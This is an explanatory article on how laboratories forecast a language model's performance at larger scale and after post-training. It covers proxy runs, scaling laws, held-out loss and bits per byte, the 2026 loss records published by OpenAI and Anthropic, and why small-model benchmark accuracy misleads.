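# Evaluations that forecast how a language model will perform at larger scale and after post-training

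## What must a laboratory decide before and during pre-training, and what does it need to forecast?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its output depends on its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. In pre-training, the first and usually longest stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a very large body of text, and each error shifts the parameters a little. The result is a base model, which continues documents well but follows instructions poorly. Developers make it usable through post-training, which is everything they do to the model after pre-training.

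Pre-training takes most of the computing power, and developers have to decide most of what goes into it before it begins. At first they can test only small models and, a little later, partly trained ones. A predictive evaluation is a measurement of such a model that is judged by how well it forecasts a later result. A benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test questions, can serve this purpose even if small models score badly on it, provided that the differences between small models carry over to large ones.

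### From proxy runs to a finished model

A laboratory starts with proxy runs, which are small training runs used only to inform a decision about a large one, the target run. Mid-training follows the main part of the target run. It is a much shorter stage on selected data, often heavy in mathematics, code and worked reasoning. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on example prompts with good answers. Many laboratories then do a round of preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers. The last stage is usually reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training reinforces the better ones.

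Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published one such pipeline in full in *Olmo 3*, including the data and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). They first trained their larger model, which has 32 billion parameters, on 5.5 trillion tokens. Mid-training added 100 billion tokens, and a further 100 billion taught the model to handle long documents. The whole sequence took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 processors (GPUs), with about 47 days for the base model and 9 for post-training. At $2 per GPU-hour, this costs about $2.75 million, excluding the earlier work of developing the recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer.

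These proportions are typical. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), for example, reports 7.1 trillion tokens of pre-training and about 100 billion of mid-training, again followed by SFT, preference tuning and RL. The later stages can repeat. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 went through SFT, then RL, then a second round of SFT on the RL model's best outputs, then RL again.

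### The decisions

At each of the following points somebody has to choose on the evidence of a model that is too small or not yet done.

- The data mixture: how much web text, code, mathematics and so on. Ettinger and colleagues trained a swarm of models with 30 million parameters, each on 3 billion tokens in different proportions, and launched about five models for every data source. From the results they fitted formulas that predict test performance from the proportions, and searched for the mixture with the best prediction. That search set the make-up of a corpus of nearly 6 trillion tokens.
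- The architecture, meaning the internal design of the network. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how the company, which hosts and builds open models, prepared SmolLM3, a model of 3 billion parameters. Its main test bed was a 1-billion-parameter model and 45 billion tokens, about a day and a half on eight GPUs, with one change at a time.
- The hyperparameters, settings that the developer fixes by hand. They include the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters) and the batch size (how much text goes into each update). The split of a budget between a bigger model and more text belongs here too. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, a study of 25 data sets at 14 model sizes, point out that badly chosen settings can spoil a comparison of something else. One data set may lose only because the learning rate did not suit the small model.
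- Whether to launch. *No Second Run* (2026), a report by SII and Xinxu AI on the 30-billion-parameter model 801-30B, describes two pilot runs that the team stopped at 1 trillion and 3 trillion tokens. It revised data and settings after each, and only then committed to a main run of about 11.8 trillion.
- Whether to continue. Hugging Face restarted SmolLM3 after 1 trillion of its 11 trillion tokens. Judging a run in the middle is awkward, because scores depend heavily on the learning rate at that moment. With a 7-billion-parameter model, Ettinger and colleagues could branch off at intervals and lower the rate to zero to see where the model stood. At 32 billion that cost too much, so they averaged the parameters of four checkpoints, 1,000 steps apart, and tested the average.
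- Which checkpoint to pass on to the next stage. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the team ran mid-training twice in parallel, merged the resulting models and let evaluations decide between the candidates.

### What a run costs, and why it happens once

The usual estimate of training compute is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and C the number of arithmetic operations. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derives the 6 by counting operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes roughly 2 operations, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to change the parameter takes about twice as many, which adds 4.

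For example, a laboratory might train a proxy model with 150 million parameters and a target model with 30 billion, both on 100 tokens per parameter, the ratio that Magnusson and colleagues used.

| | Proxy run | Target run |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 150 million | 30 billion |
| Tokens (D) | 15 billion | 3 trillion |
| Operations (6ND) | 1.35 × 10¹⁹ | 5.4 × 10²³ |
| GPU-hours | about 10 | about 400,000 |
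| Cost at $2 per GPU-hour | about $20 | about $800,000 |

The GPU-hours are based on the speed that Ettinger and colleagues reached with their 32-billion-parameter model, 1,960 tokens per second on each GPU. A very small model rarely uses a GPU that fully, so the proxy figure is a minimum. The target has 200 times as many parameters as the proxy and trains on 200 times as many tokens, so it needs 40,000 times the compute. A laboratory could train a proxy three times on each of 25 data sets and use less than 0.2% of the target's compute.

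In practice, the experiments are larger and more numerous than that. For SmolLM3, Hugging Face counted 276,480 GPU-hours for the main run and 161,280 for everything else, which included more than 100 test runs, the restart and some debugging. Proxies that use less compute require more extrapolation and are less trustworthy, so many of those tests used the full 3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens.

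A developer can typically train a large model only once, as Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) assumed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. *No Second Run* reports that this is still true in 2026, when a full-length run takes months and hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours, and most projects have money for only one. The laboratory therefore never sees how the data mixture it rejected would have performed, so even a good final model does not show that it chose the right one. Magnusson and colleagues make this criticism of earlier methods for choosing data, and they built their suite of models to supply the missing comparisons at a size they could afford to train.

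### Loss, perplexity and bits per byte

The most basic measurement of a base model is its loss on held-out text, which is text kept back from training. Suppose the text is "the cat sat", in three tokens, and the model gives the true tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 in turn. The negative natural logarithms of these are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and the loss is their average, 1.39. Lower is better, and a model that put all its probability on the right token each time would have a loss of 0. Loss is also called log-perplexity. OpenAI uses that term in the record of its own base models that it published in November 2026, and Raschka (2026) explains it with a similar example in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, here 4, which means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it had to pick among four equally likely tokens.

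Loss per token depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so it can differ between models that predict the text equally well. In base-2 logarithms, the three tokens of "The cat sat" have losses of 1, 2 and 3 bits, or 6 in all. Another model might split the same text into four tokens and also have a total loss of 6 bits. In natural logarithms, its loss per token would be 1.04 instead of 1.39, although both models gave the whole text the same probability. Bits per byte removes this difference by dividing the total loss in bits by the length of the text in bytes. "The cat sat" is 11 bytes long, so both models score 6/11, or 0.55. Ettinger and colleagues apply this measure to the correct answers of benchmark questions, which gives them a usable signal from models too small to answer the questions outright.

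### Few-shot prompting

A base model given a benchmark question may continue with another question, since a list of questions is a plausible document. Evaluators therefore use few-shot prompting, which puts a few solved examples before the real question so that the model continues the pattern. Lambert's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* gives the customary numbers as five examples for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and eight for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The evaluator can then compare the probabilities that the model gives to the answer options, or let it write an answer and check that against the key. Comparing probabilities suits weak models better, because it does not require them to produce a clean answer.

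### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to a series of small training runs to predict the loss of a larger one. Kaplan and colleagues found that when data and compute are plentiful, loss falls as a power of model size, with each doubling of the parameters multiplying it by about 0.95. Hoffmann and colleagues proposed L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β for a model with N parameters trained on D tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as it sees more tokens. Researchers estimate the five constants from small runs, then put in the N and D of the larger run. The formula also shows how to divide a compute budget between parameters and tokens, on which the two groups disagreed. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues advised a model 5.5 times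 larger and only 1.8 times the tokens, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally, by a little over three times each. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher with the same compute. They attribute the earlier advice partly to the use of a learning-rate schedule of one fixed length in the small runs, which made training on less data look worse than it was. By their account, the field spent the two years between the papers building models that were too large for their data.

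### Two forecasts

A laboratory that uses a 150-million-parameter proxy to predict how a finished 30-billion-parameter model will perform has to forecast the effects of both scale and post-training. It needs to know whether the data mixture that performs best at proxy size will still perform best at full size, and whether the better base model will still be better after SFT and RL.

Forecasts of performance at larger scale and after post-training can differ because scaling keeps the task the same and gives the model more parameters and more text, while post-training changes the task. Raschka summarizes pre-training as giving a model knowledge and post-training as letting the model access it. A base model's benchmark score therefore depends on both the model's knowledge and how readily the model shows it in the test's format, and SFT can later teach that format to every candidate.

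Suppose a laboratory adds many exam-style questions and answers to its pre-training data. Few-shot scores rise at both 150 million and 30 billion parameters, so the forecast from small to large was correct. After SFT, the advantage over a rival model may disappear, because the rival has now practised exam questions too, or it may even reverse. *No Second Run* warns that adding SFT data too early in the run, or losing variety in the model's outputs, can raise the current score but leave less room for RL to improve the model later. The laboratory cares about post-training headroom, which is how good a base model can become through post-training, rather than its current score.

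Conversely, an evaluation might help predict the results of post-training but fail to distinguish between small models. One example gives a base model a hundred attempts at each of a set of hard mathematics problems and counts the problems it solves at least once. For two large base models, these counts may well hint at which one RL can improve further. At 150 million parameters, every candidate solves none of the problems, so the counts can't distinguish between them.

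Ettinger and colleagues therefore used different methods to forecast performance at larger scale and after post-training. They used bits per byte for experiments below about 1 billion parameters. When comparing candidate mid-training mixtures, they gave the resulting models brief SFT and ran the post-training tests as well, to verify that gains in the base model survived. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the preceding generation, also describes post-training the base model to assess how well it would adapt.

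### Scoring a forecast

When a laboratory uses forecasts to choose between candidates, ranking the candidates correctly matters more than how far each forecast misses the later score. A method that overrates every candidate by five points still picks the right one. Here are four invented base models, with their benchmark averages before and after the same post-training.

| Model | Score before | Rank before | Score after | Rank after |
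|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 1 | 70 | 2 |
| B | 60 | 2 | 74 | 1 |
| C | 55 | 3 | 66 | 4 |
| D | 50 | 4 | 68 | 3 |

Rank correlation measures how closely two orders agree, from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical). The common version, Spearman's, squares the difference between each model's two ranks and adds up the squares. Here every model moves by one place, so the sum is 4. With n models the formula is 1 − 6 × sum / (n(n² − 1)), which for these four models gives 1 − 24/60 = 0.6.

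Magnusson and colleagues use decision accuracy, the share of model pairs in which the earlier scores correctly predict the later winner. Four models make six pairs, and the scores before post-training predict the winner in all but two, A against B and C against D. The decision accuracy is 4/6, or 67%, while random guessing would average 50%. Magnusson and colleagues note that this measure is nearly the same as Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, on a scale from 0 to 1.

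Neither number shows whether the forecast ranked the best model first. In the example, a laboratory that went by the scores before post-training would have chosen A, but B ended four points ahead. A different measurement that ranked the models B, D, C, A would have the same decision accuracy of 67% and a lower rank correlation of 0.4, yet it would have led the laboratory to choose B.

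## How much does pre-training loss tell a laboratory?

Loss on held-out text is the oldest predictive evaluation. Researchers wrote the first scaling laws to forecast it, and it is still easier to extrapolate than a benchmark score. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published the losses of their base models from the past several years, so outsiders can now compare these losses with the abilities of the finished models.

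### Why loss extrapolates smoothly

Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the team fitted a curve to the losses of smaller models trained in the same way, each using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and used no partial results from the run itself. The final loss was very close to the prediction.

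The formula was L(C) = aC^b + c. C is the training compute, and b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows. The constant c is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, like E in the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues. Including c can change the prediction a lot when the target uses far more compute than the small runs. Suppose the curve is L = 0.2 × C^(−0.1) + 0.7, an invented example with the target's compute set to 1. A model with a millionth of that compute has a loss of 1.50, a model with a ten-thousandth has 1.20, and the target has 0.90. A developer who fitted a power law without c to the two small models would predict 0.78 for the target. Estimating all three constants requires at least three small runs, and in practice more.

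Loss behaves this regularly partly because pre-training minimises it. Loss also reflects improvements that don't show up when answers are marked only right or wrong. A model that raises the probability of the true token from 0.1% to 1% lowers its loss on that token by 2.3, though its best guess is probably still wrong. Averaging over many tokens also reduces noise. If the loss on single tokens has a standard deviation of 2, the average over ten million independent tokens has a standard error of about 0.0006. The real error is larger because neighbouring tokens are not independent. By comparison, a benchmark of 500 questions has a standard error of over 2 percentage points for a model that gets half of them right. OpenAI said it chose loss because loss has low noise across different amounts of compute.

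The forecast applies to one training recipe. Better data or a better optimiser (the procedure that updates the parameters) moves the whole curve, so the laboratory has to fit it again. Recipes have changed so much that compute alone has become a poor guide to ability. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article on Anthropic's figures by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, considers loss a much better indicator than compute. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

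The loss curve is still useful within a single training recipe. OpenAI could not tune settings on a model as large as GPT-4, so it relied on methods that behaved predictably as runs grew, and compared the final run with the forecast to gain confidence in the training. If a run's loss drifts above the forecast, the run probably has a fault, and the team can look for it before using the rest of the compute.

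### Choosing the held-out text

If held-out text leaks into the training data, the model can memorise it, and even a small leak can noticeably lower the measured loss. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.90 on a held-out set. If it had memorised 2% of the text and its loss there were near zero, its average loss would fall to about 0.88. That drop is most of the improvement OpenAI's base models made in a typical year between 2022 and 2025. Public text is risky to use as held-out data because copies of a page may remain in the training data after the developer removes the original.

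OpenAI tested GPT-4 on a data set drawn from its internal codebase, which was large, convenient and absent from the training data. The team that trained GPT-4.5, a larger model released in February 2025, also tested on the company's codebase. According to an article on the project by Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for machine-learning developers, the team trusted loss and perplexity more than task-based benchmarks.

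The GPT-4.5 team thought of pre-training as compression. A program that predicts text well can also store it in less space, because it only needs to record how the text departs from its predictions. A loss of 0.91 corresponds to about 1.31 bits per token, and a loss of 0.76 to about 1.10. To compress new code that far, a model must have learned regularities that hold outside its training data, such as what a function is likely to do given its name and the lines that call it. OpenAI's chief scientist makes the same argument in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), the post that published the company's record, and describes most other techniques as ways to harness the intelligence that pre-training produces.

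Code is also close to work that laboratories value, since they want models that can write software and run experiments. But loss on held-out code favours models trained on more code. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, faced a more general form of this problem when they measured how much of the progress since 2019 came from better data and how much from better model design. They trained small models on each year's public data with each year's recipe. Because the data varied, they could not compare the models by loss on a fixed text, so they used ten fairly easy benchmarks, which gave noisier results. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data had raised training efficiency 12-fold and better model design 3.7-fold.

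Pre-training loss works best for comparing candidate models that share their training data and differ in architecture or settings. It works poorly for choosing the data mixture. A model trained on 40% code will probably have lower loss on an internal codebase than one trained on 10%, regardless of how the extra code affects its knowledge of history or medicine. Measuring loss separately on held-out prose, mathematics and code would show the trade-off, but the laboratory would still have to decide how much performance in one area to give up for another.

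### OpenAI's record

Pachocki published the record on 22 November 2026, partly to argue for loss as a basis for common limits on development. It covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on one fixed set of OpenAI's own code. GPT-3.5 has a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released that month, has 0.761, and an unreleased model has 0.732.

A small difference in loss can mean a large difference in the probability a model assigns to a long text. If one model's loss on a 1,000-token file is 0.01 nats per token lower than another's, it assigns the file a probability about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times as high.

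Pachocki also connects loss with ability. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) summarises his argument that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and that further "transformative capabilities" should follow at about 0.68 to 0.70. Raschka finds it fascinating how well loss still tracks the performance people perceive in real use, but he would have liked the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. OpenAI plotted dates, so a reader cannot separate the effect of bigger runs from that of better methods.

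Pre-training loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz infers in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, which are trained with RL to work through a problem at length before answering. GPT-4.5 was the exception. From GPT-5.3 on, the base models improved quickly again.

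*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the change by fitting two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. Before February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and after it by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes the unreleased model. The Swedish news site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that the ratio could be anywhere from about four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend.

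Accelerating improvement is surprising because a scaling law implies that improvement slows. If compute grows by the same factor every year, the term aC^b shrinks by the same percentage every year, so each year's fall is smaller than the last. Faster growth in compute, better methods, better data or a change in what the test measures could each overcome this slowing.

One explanation for the steep slope is that OpenAI was catching up. The LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that the company had failed to scale up pre-training for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research bearing fruit at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied its accumulated research and used computing power it already had, all in a few runs close together. The steep slope would then be temporary, and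 a laboratory that extended it into 2027 would forecast too much improvement. gw doesn't claim to know that this is true, only that any other explanation has to be more convincing.

A change of tokenizer may also have distorted the measurements. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used cl100k, while GPT-4o used the newer o200k, and Mowshowitz passes on the concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the switch. If o200k needed 3% fewer tokens for the same code, GPT-4's 0.91 would be equivalent to about 0.94 per o200k token, and GPT-4o, at about 0.904, would be a clear improvement instead of a near tie. Progress before 2026 would then have been faster than it looks, and the later acceleration smaller. Reporting the loss in bits per byte would remove this doubt.

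The held-out set is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase treats that as possible but unlikely. An unlucky choice of files would be an odd cause, since every model was tested on the same files. A change over time is a more plausible cause. For example, if code made up a larger share of the training data from 2026 on, the loss on code would fall by more than the models improved in general.

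### Anthropic's record

Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training, but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. On Anthropic's held-out text, Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus had 0.295 a year later. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, all had 0.279. Claude Mythos Preview reached 0.250 in April 2026, and an unreleased model reached 0.225 in November.

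Anthropic's figures are about a third of OpenAI's because the two companies test on different text, so the levels don't show which company has the better base model. The change in pace is easier to compare. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, then by 0.025 in the next seven months, roughly twice as fast. This slightly overstates the change, because the last point is a model that Anthropic had not yet released. According to Techkoll, METR's updated analysis similarly found that Anthropic's loss seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR suggests that part of the contrast arises because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat in the preceding years while Anthropic's kept falling. That fits the idea that OpenAI was catching up, though it doesn't rule out a real acceleration at both companies.

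### Loss against a capability index

Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of what finished models can do. The research group Epoch AI developed the index, which combines results from many benchmarks through item response theory, a method from educational testing. The method estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty on one scale. In a common form, a model's expected score on a benchmark is 1/(1 + e^(−k(A − D))), where A is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and k is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* points out that not every model has to be tested on every benchmark, because all benchmarks share the scale.

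These are values from the two companies' charts, as 机器之心 reports them. Losses are comparable only within a company.

| Company | Model | Loss | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI | o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
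| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Anthropic | Internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic | Internal model, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Anthropic | Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

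The three Sonnet models have the same loss to three decimals, yet the last scores more than 10 points above the first. GPT-4o and o3 differ by 0.002 in loss and by 22 points on the index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to RL, which could not have affected the loss figures because the developers measure loss on the base model, before RL begins. Letting the model reason before it predicts each token would not help either, since chain-of-thought, the written reasoning that such models produce before an answer, does not lower perplexity, according to Pachocki.

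GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points less, so a laboratory can't tell which finished model is stronger from loss alone. However, o3 went through large-scale RL to become a reasoning model, and GPT-4.5 did not. For someone choosing a base model, the useful comparison would be between the two base models after the same RL. OpenAI has not published one, so we don't know whether a lower loss makes a better starting point for RL. GPT-4.5's base model may well have had more room to improve in post-training.

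The table includes seven Claude models from 2026, which make 21 pairs, and in 20 of these the model with the lower loss has the higher index. The exception is the August internal model, which has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but a slightly lower index. Among the first four OpenAI models, five pairs differ in loss, and the model with the lower loss has the higher index in only three of them. One reason for the contrast is presumably that Anthropic's post-training changed less within a few months of 2026 than OpenAI's did between GPT-4o and o3. Another is that almost any measure that improves with time will put successive models in the right order. A fairer test would compare models that a laboratory had trained in the same month and then post-trained identically. Even among the recent Claude models, the August internal model and Fable 5.2 differ by only 0.001 in loss but by 3.6 points on the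 index.

OpenAI's loss and Epoch AI's capabilities index also began to improve faster at different times. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. The change came at about the time developers turned to reasoning models and RL. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat for most of that period. The loss fell steeply in 2026, but neither Epoch AI's index nor a similar one from METR shows a matching speedup.

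METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich offered a possible explanation in a note on 5 December, which Techkoll describes. Models differ in how well they predict the next token and in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. The indices let models write at length, so a model can score higher by gaining more from the extra tokens while its base loss hardly changes. OpenAI's models have varied over time in the balance between these two abilities. The explanation remains a hypothesis, and METR's notes get less review than its reports. If it is right, a laboratory needs to measure both loss and how much a base model can gain from learning to reason at length.

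### From a loss to a particular ability

Models with very different abilities can have the same average loss. In program code, most tokens are easy to predict, such as brackets, repeated names and the ends of familiar phrases. Suppose that 5% of the tokens require understanding an algorithm, and that a model has a loss of 3.0 on those and 0.80 on the rest, for an average of 0.91. It could lower the average to 0.885 by cutting its loss on the hard tokens to 2.5, or by cutting its loss on the easy ones to about 0.774. The first change would probably make the model a better programmer, but the second may not, even though the average loss is the same.

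Scaling laws can therefore forecast the average well without showing what a model at that average will be able to do. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's coding ability separately, using the coding results of smaller models, and warned that some capabilities remained hard to predict. When Pachocki published the 2026 record, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss, according to a quotation in Don't Worry About the Vase. The connection between 0.76 and mathematical discoveries was drawn only after the discoveries had been made. The range of 0.68 to 0.70 is a real forecast, but it doesn't specify an ability, so it will be hard to tell whether it came true.

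It is easier to estimate when OpenAI will reach that range. Its unreleased model has a loss of 0.732. At METR's recent rate of 0.156 a year, the company would enter the range after about two and a half months and leave it after about four. At the earlier rate of 0.022 a year, it would enter the range after about a year and a half and leave it almost a year later.

Loss is also less reliable for choosing between similar candidates. The records of OpenAI and Anthropic span years of growth in compute and large changes in method, and across differences that large, a lower loss usually goes with a more capable model. But candidates for a single run are often the same size and differ in loss by a few thousandths, and perplexity can fail to predict which of several models of the same size will do better after supervised fine-tuning.

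## Why do benchmark scores of small models mislead, and what can be measured instead?

When candidates differ by only a few thousandths in loss, a laboratory will want to test them on tasks it cares about, such as mathematics and programming. Most benchmarks report accuracy, the share of questions that a model gets right. Accuracy works well for finished models, but the accuracy of a proxy with a few hundred million parameters is often a poor guide to which candidate is better.

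### Chance, thresholds and noise

MMLU has four options per question, so random guessing scores about 25%. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) observed in *Signal and Noise* that models of up to about 1 billion parameters guess this way on multiple-choice tests. If two models both guess, the difference between their scores is due to chance, even if one has learned much more. Yes-or-no tests can be worse. Ettinger and colleagues dropped one called BoolQ because models tended to swing between mostly giving the more common answer and mostly giving the less common one. If 60% of the correct answers are "yes", such a swing can move a model's score between 60% and 40% even if it has learned nothing new.

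When a model has to write its answer, the evaluator often gives credit only for an exact match with the reference answer. If that answer is ten tokens long and the model gives each correct token probability p, it writes the whole answer correctly with probability p¹⁰.

| Probability per token | Loss per token | Chance of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 2.8% |
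| 0.9 | 0.11 | 35% |

On a test of 500 such questions, a model at 0.5 would get about one question right for every two times it took the test, a model at 0.7 would get 14 right, and a model at 0.9 about 174. The loss falls steadily from row to row, but someone who looked only at the scores would think the ability had appeared suddenly near the end.

Noise can also hide a real difference. A model with accuracy p on n questions has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 1.4 percentage points for a model that scores 30% on 1,000 questions. The difference between two such models has a standard error of about 2 points if their errors are independent, so a 2-point lead could easily be chance. Training adds more noise. Heineman and colleagues saw accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, vary over a range of 1.7 points in the last 30 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter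 model's training run. The model might have ranked differently if the run had stopped slightly earlier.

### How the wrong options disturb the score

Multiple-choice accuracy is hard to predict even when a model scores above chance. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) investigated why, using twelve benchmarks and five families of models with at most 13 billion parameters. To compute accuracy, an evaluator converts the log-probability that the model assigns to the correct answer into a probability, then divides it by the total probability of all the listed options. The model gets a point if the correct answer has the largest share.

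For each question, Schaeffer and colleagues calculated how closely the result of each scoring step followed training compute. The log-probability of the correct answer had a rank correlation with compute above 0.75 on about 90% of the ARC Challenge questions. Dividing the correct answer's probability by the total for all the options reduced that share to about 40%, and converting the result to right or wrong lowered the correlations further.

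The division causes this problem because it makes the result depend on the incorrect answer options too. Here is an invented four-option question, given to a smaller and a larger model.

| | Correct answer | Wrong options | Correct answer's share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 2% | 1%, 1%, 0.5% | 44% | right |
| Larger model | 5% | 6%, 1%, 1% | 38% | wrong |

The larger model gives the correct answer two and a half times as much probability as the smaller one does, but it loses the point because one wrong option gained even more. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and wrong options usually rise together as compute grows, perhaps because a better model learns what kind of answer would fit. However, models that give the correct answer the same probability can give the wrong options probabilities that differ by orders of magnitude.

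Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these fluctuations don't cancel out over hundreds of questions, because a shift of probability from one wrong option to another affects the score only if one of the two is competing with the correct answer. They also tried a smoother measure, the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the options' probabilities and the truth (1 for the correct answer, 0 for the others), but it was about as hard to predict as the correct answer's share. An evaluator who wants a measure as regular as loss has to leave the wrong options out of the calculation or forecast each of them separately. Leaving them out ignores something users care about, which is whether the finished model prefers the right answer to a plausible wrong one.

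### Formats and formulas

An evaluator can ask the same multiple-choice question in several ways. In the lettered format, the prompt lists the options as A, B, C and D, and the model chooses a letter. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and the evaluator measures the probability the model assigns to the full text of each answer as a continuation. In a hybrid format, the prompt lists the options without letters, and the evaluator scores their full text. The cloze format suits small models because it resembles pre-training, in which they also continue text, and doesn't require them to understand what the letters stand for.

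To score an answer a after a context x, evaluators start with its log-probability, ℓ = Σ log P(aⱼ | x, a₁ … aⱼ₋₁), which is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. This sum favours short answers because every further token lowers it, so evaluators divide ℓ by the number of characters. Another correction, pointwise mutual information (PMI), subtracts the answer's log-probability without the question, so that common phrases gain no advantage. In this invented example, the question is which of two things conducts electricity better.

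| | glass | copper wire |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability after the question | −6 | −8 |
| Number of characters | 5 | 11 |
| Log-probability per character | −1.20 | −0.73 |
| Log-probability without the question | −9 | −14 |
| PMI | 3 | 6 |

The model picks glass by raw log-probability and gets no point, but it picks copper wire with either correction. *OLMES* (2024), an evaluation standard for base models, prescribes a format and a correction for each of its tests so that results from different groups are comparable. It drew on 15 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

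The evaluator still has to turn these numbers into a score. If s is the corrected log-probability of an answer, accuracy records only whether the correct answer has the highest s. The conditional answer probability is exp(s) for the correct answer divided by the sum of exp(s) over all options. With the per-character values above, it is 0.48/(0.48 + 0.30), or 0.62. The answer probability is simply exp(s) for the correct answer, here 0.48, so the wrong options cannot disturb it. (After division by length, these are no longer true probabilities of the answers.)

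Bits per byte puts the same quantity on a logarithmic scale. It equals −ℓ/(B × ln 2), where B is the length of the correct answer in bytes, so "copper wire" gets 8/(11 × 0.69), or 1.05. In plain English text each character takes one byte, so the answer probability per character is 2 to the power of minus the bits per byte, here 2^(−1.05) = 0.48. The two measures therefore always rank two models the same way on a single question, but they can rank them differently over a whole test because the logarithm gives more weight to answers to which a model assigns very low probability.

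Bits per byte also works for tasks without multiple-choice options. The evaluator can measure it on a human-written solution to a mathematics problem or a reference program for a programming task. The measure is now common in small experiments. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026), for example, uses it to report results on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, for models with 153 million to 1.5 billion parameters. But the score depends on one particular answer, so a model that would solve the problem differently gets little credit, and a model can improve its score by learning the style of the reference solutions.

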